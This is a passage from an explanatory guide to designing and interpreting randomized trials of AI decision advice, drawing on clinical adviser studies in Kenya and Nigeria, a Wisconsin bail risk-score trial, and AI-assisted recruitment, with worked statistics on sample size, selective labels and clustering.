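If the outcome occurs in a share p₁ of cases in one arm and p₂ in the other, a trial with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs approximately this many cases in each arm:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. The table applies the formula to rates like those in the Penda studies. The formula treats patients as independent, so a trial that randomizes whole clinicians usually needs more cases than the table shows.

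| Outcome | Without adviser | With adviser | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment error found in the record | 57% | 50% | 800 |
| Treatment failure, halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failure, cut by a quarter | 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Hospitalization or death, cut by a quarter | 0.4% | 0.3% | 55,000 |

The last row is close to the trial's actual result, in which 0.4% of patients without the adviser and 0.3% of those with it were hospitalized or died. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations showing that a trial of such events would need more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend theirs. Because these events are so rare, finding no sign of harm among about 9,700 patients does not rule out the possibility that the adviser occasionally causes serious harm.

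Even a very large trial could miss benefits if it measured only treatment failure within 14 days. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary-care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Better reasoning about a cold, for example, would do little to change the measured outcome. Other benefits appear only after the 14 days. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the AI adviser with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. If she had missed them, the child might well have gone two weeks without anything that counted as treatment failure. This single case can't show how often the measure misses such benefits.

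What patients do afterward can even make worse decisions look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medication later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients who expected medicine were happier to get some, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that judged its adviser by whether patients went elsewhere could reward unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

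### Checking the record against the patient

The Penda studies leave open whether better notes reflected better decisions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having physicians examine the same patients as community health workers. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, a health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently, so the AI never affected anyone's care. Afterward the physician rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

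The study compared each health worker's first and second plans and had no separate arm without advice. This comparison removes differences between patients and between workers, but it assumes that workers put as much effort into the first plan as they would have if no comments were coming.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had examined the patients found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. The share of plans that left out a needed medication fell by 2.5 points, but health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

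For 59 of the patients, academic physicians reviewed the two plans from the records alone. They judged that the comments cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients put the reduction at 4 points, which was not statistically significant. With so few patients, the intervals around the two figures overlap. The two groups disagreed more clearly about which plan would do less harm. The academic reviewers chose the revised plan more often than the original, by 25 points, while the examining physicians chose it less often, by 7 points. The researchers had picked these 59 patients because their ratings were serious or had changed a lot, so the figures do not describe patients in general.

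Most of the disagreement between the reviewers and the examining physicians seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the reviewers expected greater benefits from the extra care the AI recommended. The reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the examining physicians had met the patients and may have known that the extra treatment would not work for them. The study does not establish which group was right, or whether better writing misled the reviewers.

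Laboratory tests avoid this dispute for the conditions they cover. Abaluck and colleagues tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia, whether or not a clinician had ordered a test. After reading the AI's comments, health workers ordered fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for the other two conditions. They did not find significantly more cases of any of the three. One of the 27 anemia tests they added was positive (3.7%). The researchers' screening found anemia in 11% of patients, so the added tests were less well targeted than testing everyone with symptoms. The share of patients who received the wrong treatment for these conditions did not change significantly either. The laboratory tests did not cover high blood pressure, where the reviewers had seen the gains.

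The health workers were poor at separating helpful recommendations from unhelpful ones. The model recommended about 3.8 changes per patient. Roughly 2.0 of these were helpful, meaning they would have brought the plan closer to the examining physician's, and 1.3 were unhelpful, meaning they would have moved it further away. Based on the averages in the paper, health workers followed 37% of the helpful recommendations and 34% of the unhelpful ones. They did better on prescriptions, where they followed 52% of the helpful recommendations and 35% of the unhelpful ones, than on laboratory tests, where they followed 48% and 45%. The cancer-classification experiment described earlier showed a similar pattern.

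The researchers treated the physician's plan as correct, which it sometimes was not, and used a language model to do the sorting, but these figures still help to explain the small overall effect. A further check, in which the researchers gave the AI the symptoms recorded by the physician instead of those recorded by the health worker, also helps to explain it. The AI's advice on tests improved, so part of the problem was that it could only comment on what the health worker had noticed and written down. But even with the physician's record of symptoms, it made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

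### Patient outcomes in other primary-care studies

Few studies of AI advice in primary care have measured what happens to patients. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies of such systems published from 2011 through 2025. Only two were trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. In one, asthma attacks were about as common among children whose clinicians had the system (12%) as among the others (15%). In the other, 60% of physiotherapy patients improved on a measure of everyday function when the therapist had the system, compared with 70% when the therapist did not.

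Results were mixed for outcomes further from patients' health, such as diagnoses. An AI that reads heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weak heartbeat from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients, while an AI that searches medical records for signs of dementia did not increase diagnoses when used alone. Jain and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. They want future trials to measure both decisions and patient outcomes, because existing studies usually measured only one, in different diseases, and so cannot show whether changing decisions changes patient outcomes.

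*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and similarly found more consistent gains in workflow than in patients' health. The two reviews share four studies, so their findings are not independent, and neither includes the work at Penda or in Kano. The second review also found that only two of the 11 studies specified safety outcomes in advance and that none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. Agreement is a poor main outcome, but if a trial finds no benefit and did not measure agreement, researchers cannot tell whether the advice was bad or clinicians ignored good advice.

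### Fixing the primary outcome and the cost of errors

A trial's primary outcome is the result on which its main conclusion will rest. Like the estimand, it belongs in the plan, because a trial with many outcomes will usually produce at least one encouraging result. If an adviser has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. An adviser can also have a real effect on one outcome and not on another. In its headline on the Penda trial, the University of Birmingham reported that the adviser improved clinicians' decisions, but according to the published abstract, it did not reduce treatment failure, which was the primary outcome.

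Researchers should define the outcome precisely in the plan, since "treatment failure" could mean many things. They should specify which events count, over what period, who judges them and what the judges are allowed to see. They should also specify the statistical model, including any adjustment for clinics, and the smallest effect that would change the organization's decision. For an adviser that costs 4 cents a patient, that effect may be far smaller than a halving of failures. The researchers can then work out whether they can afford a trial large enough to detect it. If they cannot, a well-chosen measure of decision quality may be a better primary outcome than a patient outcome that is almost certain to be inconclusive.

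Most decisions can go wrong in two directions, and the two mistakes rarely cost the same. The plan therefore needs a price for each:

average cost of errors = (share of cases wrongly missed × cost of a miss) + (share of cases wrongly acted on × cost of a false alarm)

In Kano, the AI's comments led health workers to add 15 tests for urinary tract infection, of which one was positive. If a missed infection and an unnecessary test count as equal errors, the change looks bad, because it added 14 errors and removed one. But each test cost about 50 cents, so finding that infection cost about $7.50, which may well be worth it. Including the patients' time and the risk of antibiotic resistance could change the answer again. If researchers decide how to weigh these factors after seeing the results, they can reach whichever conclusion they prefer.

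Abaluck and colleagues decided in advance how to weight errors by the healthy time a patient would lose. They used published research and their own calculations to estimate the loss from particular clinical mistakes in Nigeria, with separate scales for adults and children. The physicians then placed each care plan on the scale. Patients would have lost an average of about 1,018 hours, or six weeks, under the original plans. The AI's comments lowered this by 147 hours, but the interval ran from roughly 840 hours fewer to 545 hours more. Weighting errors by harm brought the outcome closer to what matters but made the estimate less precise, probably because a few very serious mistakes dominate the average. The share of plans with a severe loss, a simpler measure and one of the study's prespecified primary outcomes, fell by about 1 percentage point, which was significant only at the 10% level.

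Researchers can change a trial's analysis plan if they do so openly. For almost the first month in Kano, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, and they tended to judge whichever plan they saw first more harshly. When the researchers discovered this, they registered a change: they would use only later visits for the physicians' ratings, but keep all 660 patients for comparisons that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

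## Measuring decisions whose outcomes are only partly observed

In Kano, researchers could test patients for malaria whether or not a health worker had ordered the test. Often this is impossible because the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and the same difficulty arises with the rejected job applicants and detained defendants mentioned earlier. This is called the selective labels problem because the outcome, or "label", is available only for cases decided one way. Those cases do not represent the rest, since staff chose them for a reason.

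Suppose two loan officers each review the same 100 applications, 70 from people who would repay and 30 from people who would default.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 60 | 18 |
| Approved, defaults | 10 | 2 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 10 | 52 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 20 | 28 |
| Default rate among approved loans | 14% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 46 |

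Officer B is wrong more than half the time, but nearly all of B's mistakes are rejections of good customers. The bank sees only how the approved loans turned out, so B looks better. B might still suit a bank that loses more than about five times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, since B gives up 42 good loans to avoid 8 defaults. But the bank cannot work that out without knowing whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

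AI advice can create the same illusion. Advice that makes staff stricter will usually lower the default rate among approved loans, even if it doesn't help them predict who will repay. Testing the AI on old loans doesn't solve the problem, because the records include only applicants whom an earlier officer approved.

### A bail trial in Wisconsin

The Dane County bail trial is the best-documented attempt to address this problem. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. The assessment also flags a high risk of violent crime. A formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return to court.

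The trial reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used case numbers for random assignment. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the court a printout of the score and recommendation only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not steer a case into one arm. In both arms the court had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could hear from the lawyers.

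Court commissioners made the decisions, though Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the commissioners as a single judge. Their analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. In an interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that bail varied less in type and amount when commissioners had the printout. More uniform decisions are not necessarily better, and to find out whether these were, the researchers had to deal with the missing outcomes.

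### What randomizing the advice reveals

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond. There are four possibilities:

- A false negative is a person who gets a signature bond and commits a new crime.
- A true negative is a person who gets a signature bond and does not.
- A true positive is a person who has to post cash bail and would have committed a new crime on a signature bond.
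- A false positive is a person who has to post cash bail and would not have.

The court records show how many false negatives and true negatives there were among people given signature bonds. They show only the total number of people given cash bail, because nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

Random assignment helps because showing a commissioner a printout cannot change whom the police have already arrested. On average, therefore, the share of people who would offend on a signature bond is the same in both arms. Each of those people is either a false negative or a true positive, so:

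true positives with advice + false negatives with advice = true positives without advice + false negatives without advice

Rearranging gives the change that the advice causes:

change in true positives = −(change in false negatives)

If fewer people offend after getting a signature bond, the missing offenders must be among those who had to post cash bail. The same argument applies to people who would not offend:

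change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

Wrong decisions are false negatives plus false positives, so the change in their share is:

change in wrong decisions = change in false negatives − change in true negatives

The records contain every quantity on the right-hand side. In an early version of the Wisconsin data, published by Imai and colleagues, commissioners gave signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout, and 211 of those people later committed a new crime. They gave signature bonds in 705 of the 948 cases with the printout, and 202 of those people later committed a new crime.

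| Share of all cases | Without advice | With advice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 22.38% | 21.31% | −1.07 |
| True negatives | 52.39% | 53.06% | +0.67 |
| True positives | unknown | unknown | +1.07 |
| False positives | unknown | unknown | −0.67 |
| All cash bail | 25.24% | 25.63% | +0.39 |

The share of wrong decisions fell by 1.07 + 0.67 = 1.74 percentage points, but the error rate in either arm is known much less precisely. Without advice, the commissioners could have been wrong in anywhere from 22% of cases, if every cash bail was justified, to 48%, if none was.

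A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about a 9-point drop in the rate of wrong decisions to about a 5-point rise. The unchanged error rate mentioned earlier comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for each person's characteristics. They also found no significant change in false negatives or false positives, and they call their estimates relatively precise. But an improvement of two or three points would matter to a court with thousands of cases, and a trial of this size could easily miss it.

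The method assumes nothing about how commissioners decide or what they notice in the courtroom, but it does assume that the advice affects a person's behavior only through the bail decision. The trial's final report, summarized by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, gives two reasons to doubt this. The prosecuting and defense attorneys also saw the score, so a defense attorney could have warned a client about it. The recommendation also covered supervision after release, which the analysis of bail decisions leaves out. If the printout led commissioners to supervise some people more closely on the same signature bond, those people may have behaved differently, and the two sides of the equation would no longer be equal. The method also assumes that the advice in one case does not affect decisions in later cases.

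### Why an AI deciding alone can usually only be bounded

The trial had no arm in which the score decided alone, but researchers know what it would have recommended in every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues report how often commissioners without the printout made the same decision:

| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
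| Commissioner requires cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In the 510 and the 149 cases, the score and the commissioner agree, so they are right or wrong together and these cases don't affect the difference in their error rates. In the 195 cases, the commissioner gave a signature bond where the score would have required cash bail, and the records show whether the commissioner was right. In the other 89, the commissioner required cash bail and the score would not have, and the records cannot show which was right. Across those 89 cases, the score could make anywhere from 89 fewer errors than the commissioner to 89 more. That span of 178 errors is 19% of the 943 cases, so this arm can only place the difference in error rates within a range 19 percentage points wide.

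Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range using the other arm, where commissioners gave signature bonds to more of the people scored as safe. Reducing it to a single value would require either an arm in which decisions follow the score or a further assumption about the missing outcomes. The range is narrow when human decision-makers and the AI mostly agree, or at least when the humans rarely refuse someone the AI recommends accepting.

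A range can still give a clear answer. Letting the score decide would add a false positive for every person among the 195 who stayed out of trouble, and could remove at most 89. If 90 or more of the 195 stayed out of trouble, the score must produce more false positives than the commissioners, regardless of how the 89 would have behaved. About 70% of everyone who got a signature bond in this arm stayed out of trouble, though the rate may well be lower among people the score considered risky.

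Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would produce more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners, with no clear difference in false negatives (signature bonds followed by a new crime). The choice between them depends on how bad each mistake is considered. The researchers estimate that the commissioners are preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the results are inconclusive, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

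The same method can evaluate an AI that played no part in the trial if researchers can generate its decisions for the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the commissioners. But Llama 3 is old by now and, unlike the commissioners, had neither the police account nor the lawyers' arguments, so the result is little evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

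The best simple rule for deciding when to show commissioners the score was to show it only for people with fairly high scores and a flag for violence. This rule lowered the estimated share of wrong decisions by just 1 percentage point.

### Accurate decisions that change little

If a person would commit a new crime with or without cash bail, requiring bail counts as a true positive even though it doesn't prevent the crime. This weakness in the definition of accuracy may matter a great deal in Dane County, where Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions would let commissioners prevent few crimes through their choice of bond.

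Imai and colleagues developed a method that separates these preventable cases from people who would offend under either decision and people who would offend under neither. This gets closer to what a court wants to know, but it needs stronger assumptions because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions. Cash bail is also an imperfect proxy for detention. Some people pay it and go home, while others stay in jail despite a signature bond, for instance because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

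The final report on the whole trial found that the advice changed decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. But the two arms did not differ significantly in new crimes (committed by 28% of people in the advice arm and 27% in the other), missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues speculate that the score predicted risk poorly and that bail did little to deter people.

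Their summary says the tool "simply had no effect", which overstates the result. If 1,891 cases were about 40% of the total, the trial had roughly 4,700 cases, and the margin of error on the difference in new crime was about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. The trial makes a large effect on crime unlikely, but it can't rule out a small increase or decrease.

Research on other courts has found similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, and concluded that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions. They separate three questions that people often confuse: whether a score predicts behavior, whether it predicts behavior better than a judge does, and whether giving it to a judge changes the judge's decisions.

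A review of six bail tools reported AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to one who does not, so a coin flip would get 0.5. The tools therefore predict better than chance, but they often rank people in the wrong order. Comparisons with judges gave mixed results, partly because researchers using ordinary court records face selective labels and don't have random assignment to help address them.

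Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and most of their evidence comes from the United States. Nearly all the tools in use are simple statistical scores, not modern machine learning. Their conclusion fairly summarizes what these scores have done, but I would not use it to predict what a court would gain from a much better adviser.

### Finding out what happened to the other cases

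Statistical methods can do only so much with outcomes that nobody observed. Sometimes an organization can go and observe some of them.

Random audits suit tax offices and other inspectorates, which can usually find out the truth about a case they would otherwise have left alone. In a trial like the Senegalese one, auditing a random sample of the firms that neither the inspectors nor the algorithm chose would show how much evasion both miss. But most random audits find nothing when violations are rare. If 2% of the unselected firms are evading tax, 500 audits will find only about ten evaders.

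A lender has to go further and approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. Suppose a bank whose staff resemble Officer B would normally reject 8,000 applications a year, and it approves 200 of them at random. If 130 of those borrowers repay, the bank can estimate that 65% of the people it rejects would have repaid, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The estimate costs the bank whatever it loses on the 70 defaults, minus what it earns from the other 130 loans.

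The sample can be much smaller if the bank only wants to compare its staff with an AI deciding alone. As in the bail example, the only missing outcomes that matter are those of applications that staff reject and the AI would approve, so the bank need only approve a random sample of these. It could limit its losses further by sampling only borderline applications, but it would then learn nothing about the others. A court can hardly do this, because it would have to release randomly chosen people whom a commissioner had judged too risky.

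A gentler option is to let two selection methods each choose a shortlist and send everyone on either list to the same assessor, who does not know which method chose whom. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind at micro1, an online recruitment platform. A junior software job attracted about 37,000 applications, and the researchers kept 34,493 people after removing anyone who had applied more than once.

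The trial randomly assigned 70% of applicants to an AI-assisted process and the rest to ordinary résumé screening. In the AI-assisted arm, a language model invited applicants to a 30- to 40-minute spoken interview with a short coding task, then rated their skills in a report for recruiters. Recruiters in each arm chose 35 people for a final interview with a hiring manager, who saw their résumés but not the AI's reports. Of these finalists, 54% from the AI-assisted arm passed, compared with 34% from the other arm.

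Besides advising recruiters, this AI produced new information by interviewing candidates. It also changed the candidate pool, because only 25% of those invited completed the interview and recruiters in practice ignored the rest. The higher pass rate may therefore reflect better information, more motivated candidates, or both.

The size of the trial is also misleading, since the main result depends on only 70 finalists, of whom 19 passed in one arm and 12 in the other. The 20-percentage-point difference in pass rates has a 95% interval from about −3 to 43. When the researchers randomly shuffled the finalists between the arms, a difference at least this large appeared 15% of the time.

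Fixing both shortlists at 35 partly prevents either method from looking good merely by being stricter, as Officer B did. Recruiters in the AI-assisted arm could still be more selective because they chose from almost three times as many applicants. Aka and colleagues simulated this advantage and found that it could account for 4.5 points of the difference under one assumption about the applicants' quality and none under another.

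Their other experiment is a better test of advice. For four technical jobs, 1,108 applicants completed the AI interview, and the researchers then randomized whether recruiters saw each applicant's report. Every candidate in both arms had been willing to do the interview, so motivation could not explain the result. Of those shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. This difference was less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.034). But each recruiter worked in only one arm, so some of it could come from differences between recruiters.

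When Aka and colleagues adjust for résumé scores and other characteristics, the difference in this experiment rises from 17 points to 29. I would rely on the unadjusted figure. Recruiters who saw the report chose people with weaker résumés and stronger interview ratings, so the weaker résumés were an effect of the advice. The adjusted figure compares candidates with similar résumés, but an employer wants to know which shortlist is better as a whole.

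A blinded final interview can still be a poor measure of how well someone would do the job, and an AI that interviews candidates may simply be good at finding people who interview well. The researchers had no data on performance after hiring, and two of them work at micro1. The final interview also does not show how many good candidates both methods rejected. Measuring that would require interviewing a random sample of the people on neither list.

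Outside records can sometimes supply some of the missing outcomes. Aka and colleagues looked up 3,641 applicants on LinkedIn five months later. Of those who had completed the AI interview and failed it, 21% listed new jobs, compared with 16% of those who had never completed it. The LinkedIn data provide an outcome for people the platform rejected, but a new job may show how hard someone was looking for work more than how well they would have done it.

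## Choosing whom or what to randomize, and for how long

The Wisconsin trial randomized cases and showed court commissioners a risk score in every second one, while the Penda trial randomized clinicians and gave half of them an AI adviser for all their patients. People who have advice in about half their cases may decide differently from people who always have it, so the Wisconsin design may not show how people would decide in an organization that provides advice on every case.

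The unit of randomization is whatever a trial assigns as a whole to an arm. It can be a case, a worker, a team, a site or a period of time.

| Unit | What the trial estimates | What contaminates it | Cost in sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | The effect of advice on one case, for people who get it on some of their other cases | People apply what the advice taught them to cases without it | Lowest, because each person provides both kinds of case |
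| Worker | The effect of giving someone advice on every case | Colleagues in different arms talk or share cases | Higher, because workers differ from one another |
| Team | The same, plus any change in how colleagues work together | Staff move between teams | Higher again, because there are fewer teams than workers |
| Site | The effect of adopting the adviser throughout a workplace | Little, unless staff or customers move between sites | Usually the highest |
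| Period | The effect of switching the advice on for a day, a week or a month | Habits carry over into periods without advice | Depends on how often the trial can switch |

How people work often limits what a trial can randomize. Colorado's social workers decide in teams, so a trial could not give the score to one member and keep it from the others. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Hill, Birkinshaw and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that guides British clinicians in treating joint, back and muscle pain. Once a general practice had installed the tool, every clinician there could open it, so the researchers randomized whole practices.

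Even then, the arms can mix. Penda's clinicians shared clinics with colleagues in the other arm, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the adviser. Agweyu and colleagues left 254 visits out of the main analysis because it was unclear which arm they belonged to. Mixing makes the arms more alike, so it usually pulls the estimated effect toward zero.

### Why 9,347 patients may count as 1,700

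Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because clinicians have habits and see particular kinds of patients. Another patient of the same clinician therefore adds less information than a patient of someone new. Statisticians call a group of cases that a trial assigns together, such as all the patients of one clinician, a cluster. The intracluster correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. With m cases in each cluster:

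design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. The Penda trial's main analysis covered 9,347 patients and 103 clinicians, or about 91 patients per clinician.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9,347 |
| 0.006 | 1.5 | about 6,100 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | about 4,900 |
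| 0.05 | 5.5 | about 1,700 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. That is plausible for treatment failure, which depends heavily on the patient's illness. Clinicians probably differ much more in how they write notes, so ρ could be higher for outcomes based on the notes. A trial with plenty of data on treatment failure can therefore have too little for those outcomes.

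Adding patients per clinician helps little once ρ is large. If ρ is 0.05, doubling the number of patients per clinician raises the equivalent number from about 1,700 to 1,900, and no number of patients could raise it above 103 ÷ 0.05 = 2,060. Doubling the number of clinicians raises it to 3,400. Running a trial longer with the same people is therefore usually a poor substitute for recruiting more decision-makers. The formula assumes that clusters are equal in size, and uneven clusters lose more information.

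Large clusters greatly reduce the effective sample size even when ρ is small. Hill and colleagues' trial included 10,182 patients in 19 practices, or about 536 per practice. The researchers assumed a ρ of 0.01 when planning the trial, which gives a design effect of 6.3, so the patients provide about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. With only 10 practices in one arm and 9 in the other, most of the better-run practices could also easily end up in the same arm by chance.

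Randomizing sites keeps the trial arms separate only if the analysis compares patients by the arm their site was assigned to. Clinicians in the practices that had the British tool used it for 8.6% of eligible patients. When Hill and colleagues compared all patients as assigned, the only improvement they found was in advice on self-management. In their primary analysis, they instead compared 60 patients for whom clinicians had used the tool with 60 from the control practices, and found poor care in 3% and 25% respectively. But clinicians chose when to use the tool, so this comparison was not randomized. It was also uneven, because reviewers counted poor care at any visit in three months for control patients, but for patients in the tool group only at visits where the clinician had used the tool.

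### When advice on one case changes the next decision

When cases rather than people are randomized, each person decides some cases with advice and some without, so differences between people largely cancel out. This works well if people treat every case separately. But a commissioner who has seen hundreds of risk scores may have learned what raises them and may apply that knowledge when no score is available. The cases without advice then no longer show how the commissioner would have decided if the score had never existed.

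The share of cases with advice can also affect how seriously people take it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, call the probability that a judge follows a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected her responsiveness. They describe three ways in which a trial could alter it:

- Under treatment exposure, a judge who sees the score more often relies on it more, because she prefers to decide every case in the same way.
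- Under a capacity constraint, a judge who sees many high-risk warnings responds to fewer of them.
- Under low trust, a judge who sees the score make many mistakes follows it less. This requires her to find out that it was wrong, which in bail cases she often cannot.

Suppose, for example, that following the score every time would raise the share of defendants detained by 20 percentage points. In the first court, judges' responsiveness starts at 20% and rises linearly with the share of cases that have a score, reaching 60% if every case has one. If the trial provides scores in half the cases, responsiveness settles at 40%, and the trial would measure an increase in detention of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. Full deployment would increase detention by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points.

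In the second court, responsiveness starts at 50% and drops by 4 points for every 10% of cases in which the judge sees a high-risk warning. In the trial, judges see a warning in 25% of their cases, so responsiveness is 40% and the estimated effect is again 8 points. Half of all scores are high-risk, so with full deployment judges would see a warning in 50% of cases, responsiveness would fall to 30%, and the effect would be 6 points. Both trials would produce the same estimate, which would be too low for full deployment in the first court and too high in the second.

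Raji and Liu's remedy is to randomize judges as well as cases, so that some judges always have the score and others never do. To see how much this could change a result, they used the Wisconsin data to simulate several judges who responded to exposure as in the first court. The estimated effect on decisions changed up to tenfold for nonwhite women, and very little for white men, when one simulated judge had the score in every case and another in none, instead of both having it in half their cases. Because the researchers built this behavior into the simulated judges, the simulation shows how far off a trial could be if judges behave this way, but it is not evidence that the Wisconsin commissioners did.

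Imai and colleagues checked the Wisconsin trial for such effects and found no sign of them. Raji and Liu argue that the check could not have detected this kind, because it tested whether the order of cases with and without the score mattered. Reordering the cases leaves the share with a score at one half, and after enough cases a judge who responds to that share will have settled into a steady habit. Detecting the effect would require people who see the score in different shares of their cases, and the Wisconsin trial had none.

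### Four effects of repeated advice

Researchers have to decide when to measure the result, even in a trial that gives people advice on every case. After using an adviser for three months, someone may trust it more than on the first day, or may have stopped reading its advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four estimands that separate these possibilities. Each compares the outcomes of decisions made at the same time by people with different histories of advice.

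Suppose that in week 12 of a trial, clinicians who have never had AI advice are right in 70% of cases. Clinicians who get it for the first time that week are right in 76%, those who have had it since the start in 72%, and those who have just lost it in 67%.

| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Advice throughout, against never | 72 − 70 = +2 points |
| Immediate | Advice for the first time, against never | 76 − 70 = +6 points |
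| Habituation | Advice throughout, against advice for the first time | 72 − 76 = −4 points |
| Skilling | Advice until now and then none, against never | 67 − 70 = −3 points |

The accuracy of clinicians with first-time advice cancels out when the immediate and habituation effects are added, so:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

A one-week trial of this adviser would measure a gain of close to 6 points, which the organization might count on for years. A 12-week trial with two arms would measure a gain of 2 points in its last week, and the organization might drop an adviser that could help much more. If the organization knew about both the +6 and the −4, it could try to keep the initial benefit. Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training and showing advice only on the cases where it helps most.

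The same 2 points could also be the sum of an immediate effect of −3 and a habituation effect of +5. Staff would then make worse decisions while they learned to use the adviser, and the sensible response would be to let them practice before using it on real cases.

A negative habituation effect may mean that staff have started accepting everything the AI recommends, or that they have started ignoring it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out what went wrong. Switch rates would also help, because they rise for both good and bad advice when staff accept everything and fall for both when staff ignore the AI.

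To separate habituation from other changes over time, a trial can give some people advice for the first time in a later week. Suppose the benefit falls from 6 points in week 1 to 2 points in week 12. Habituation may be the cause, but staff without the adviser may also have become more experienced, leaving less room for improvement, or the cases may have changed. The decline is due entirely to habituation if people who first receive advice in week 12 gain 6 points, and not at all if they gain only 2.

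### Starting and stopping advice at different times

A trial can measure all four effects if some people gain the adviser and others lose it along the way. Wang and Baiocchi call their version a stepped double wedge, after the shape the schedule makes on paper. With three months, it has six groups:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Never | None | None | None |
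| Starts in month 2 | None | Advice | Advice |
| Starts in month 3 | None | None | Advice |
| Stops in month 2 | Advice | None | None |
| Stops in month 3 | Advice | Advice | None |

In month 2, researchers measure the immediate effect by comparing the group that has just started getting advice with everyone who has not had it yet. They measure the habituation effect by comparing everyone who has had advice from the beginning with the group that has just started, and the skilling effect by comparing the group that has just stopped getting advice with everyone who has not had it yet. Because each comparison is within one month, a busy season or a change in the cases affects both sides equally.

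An ordinary stepped wedge only staggers when groups start using the adviser. It suits an organization that intends to give everyone the adviser eventually and can randomize the order. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes such a rollout, by team, for a tool that helps people check automated work. The analysis would have to control for calendar month. More teams have the tool in later months, so any general improvement over time would otherwise look like an effect of the tool. Staggered starts alone cannot show what happens to people who lose the adviser.

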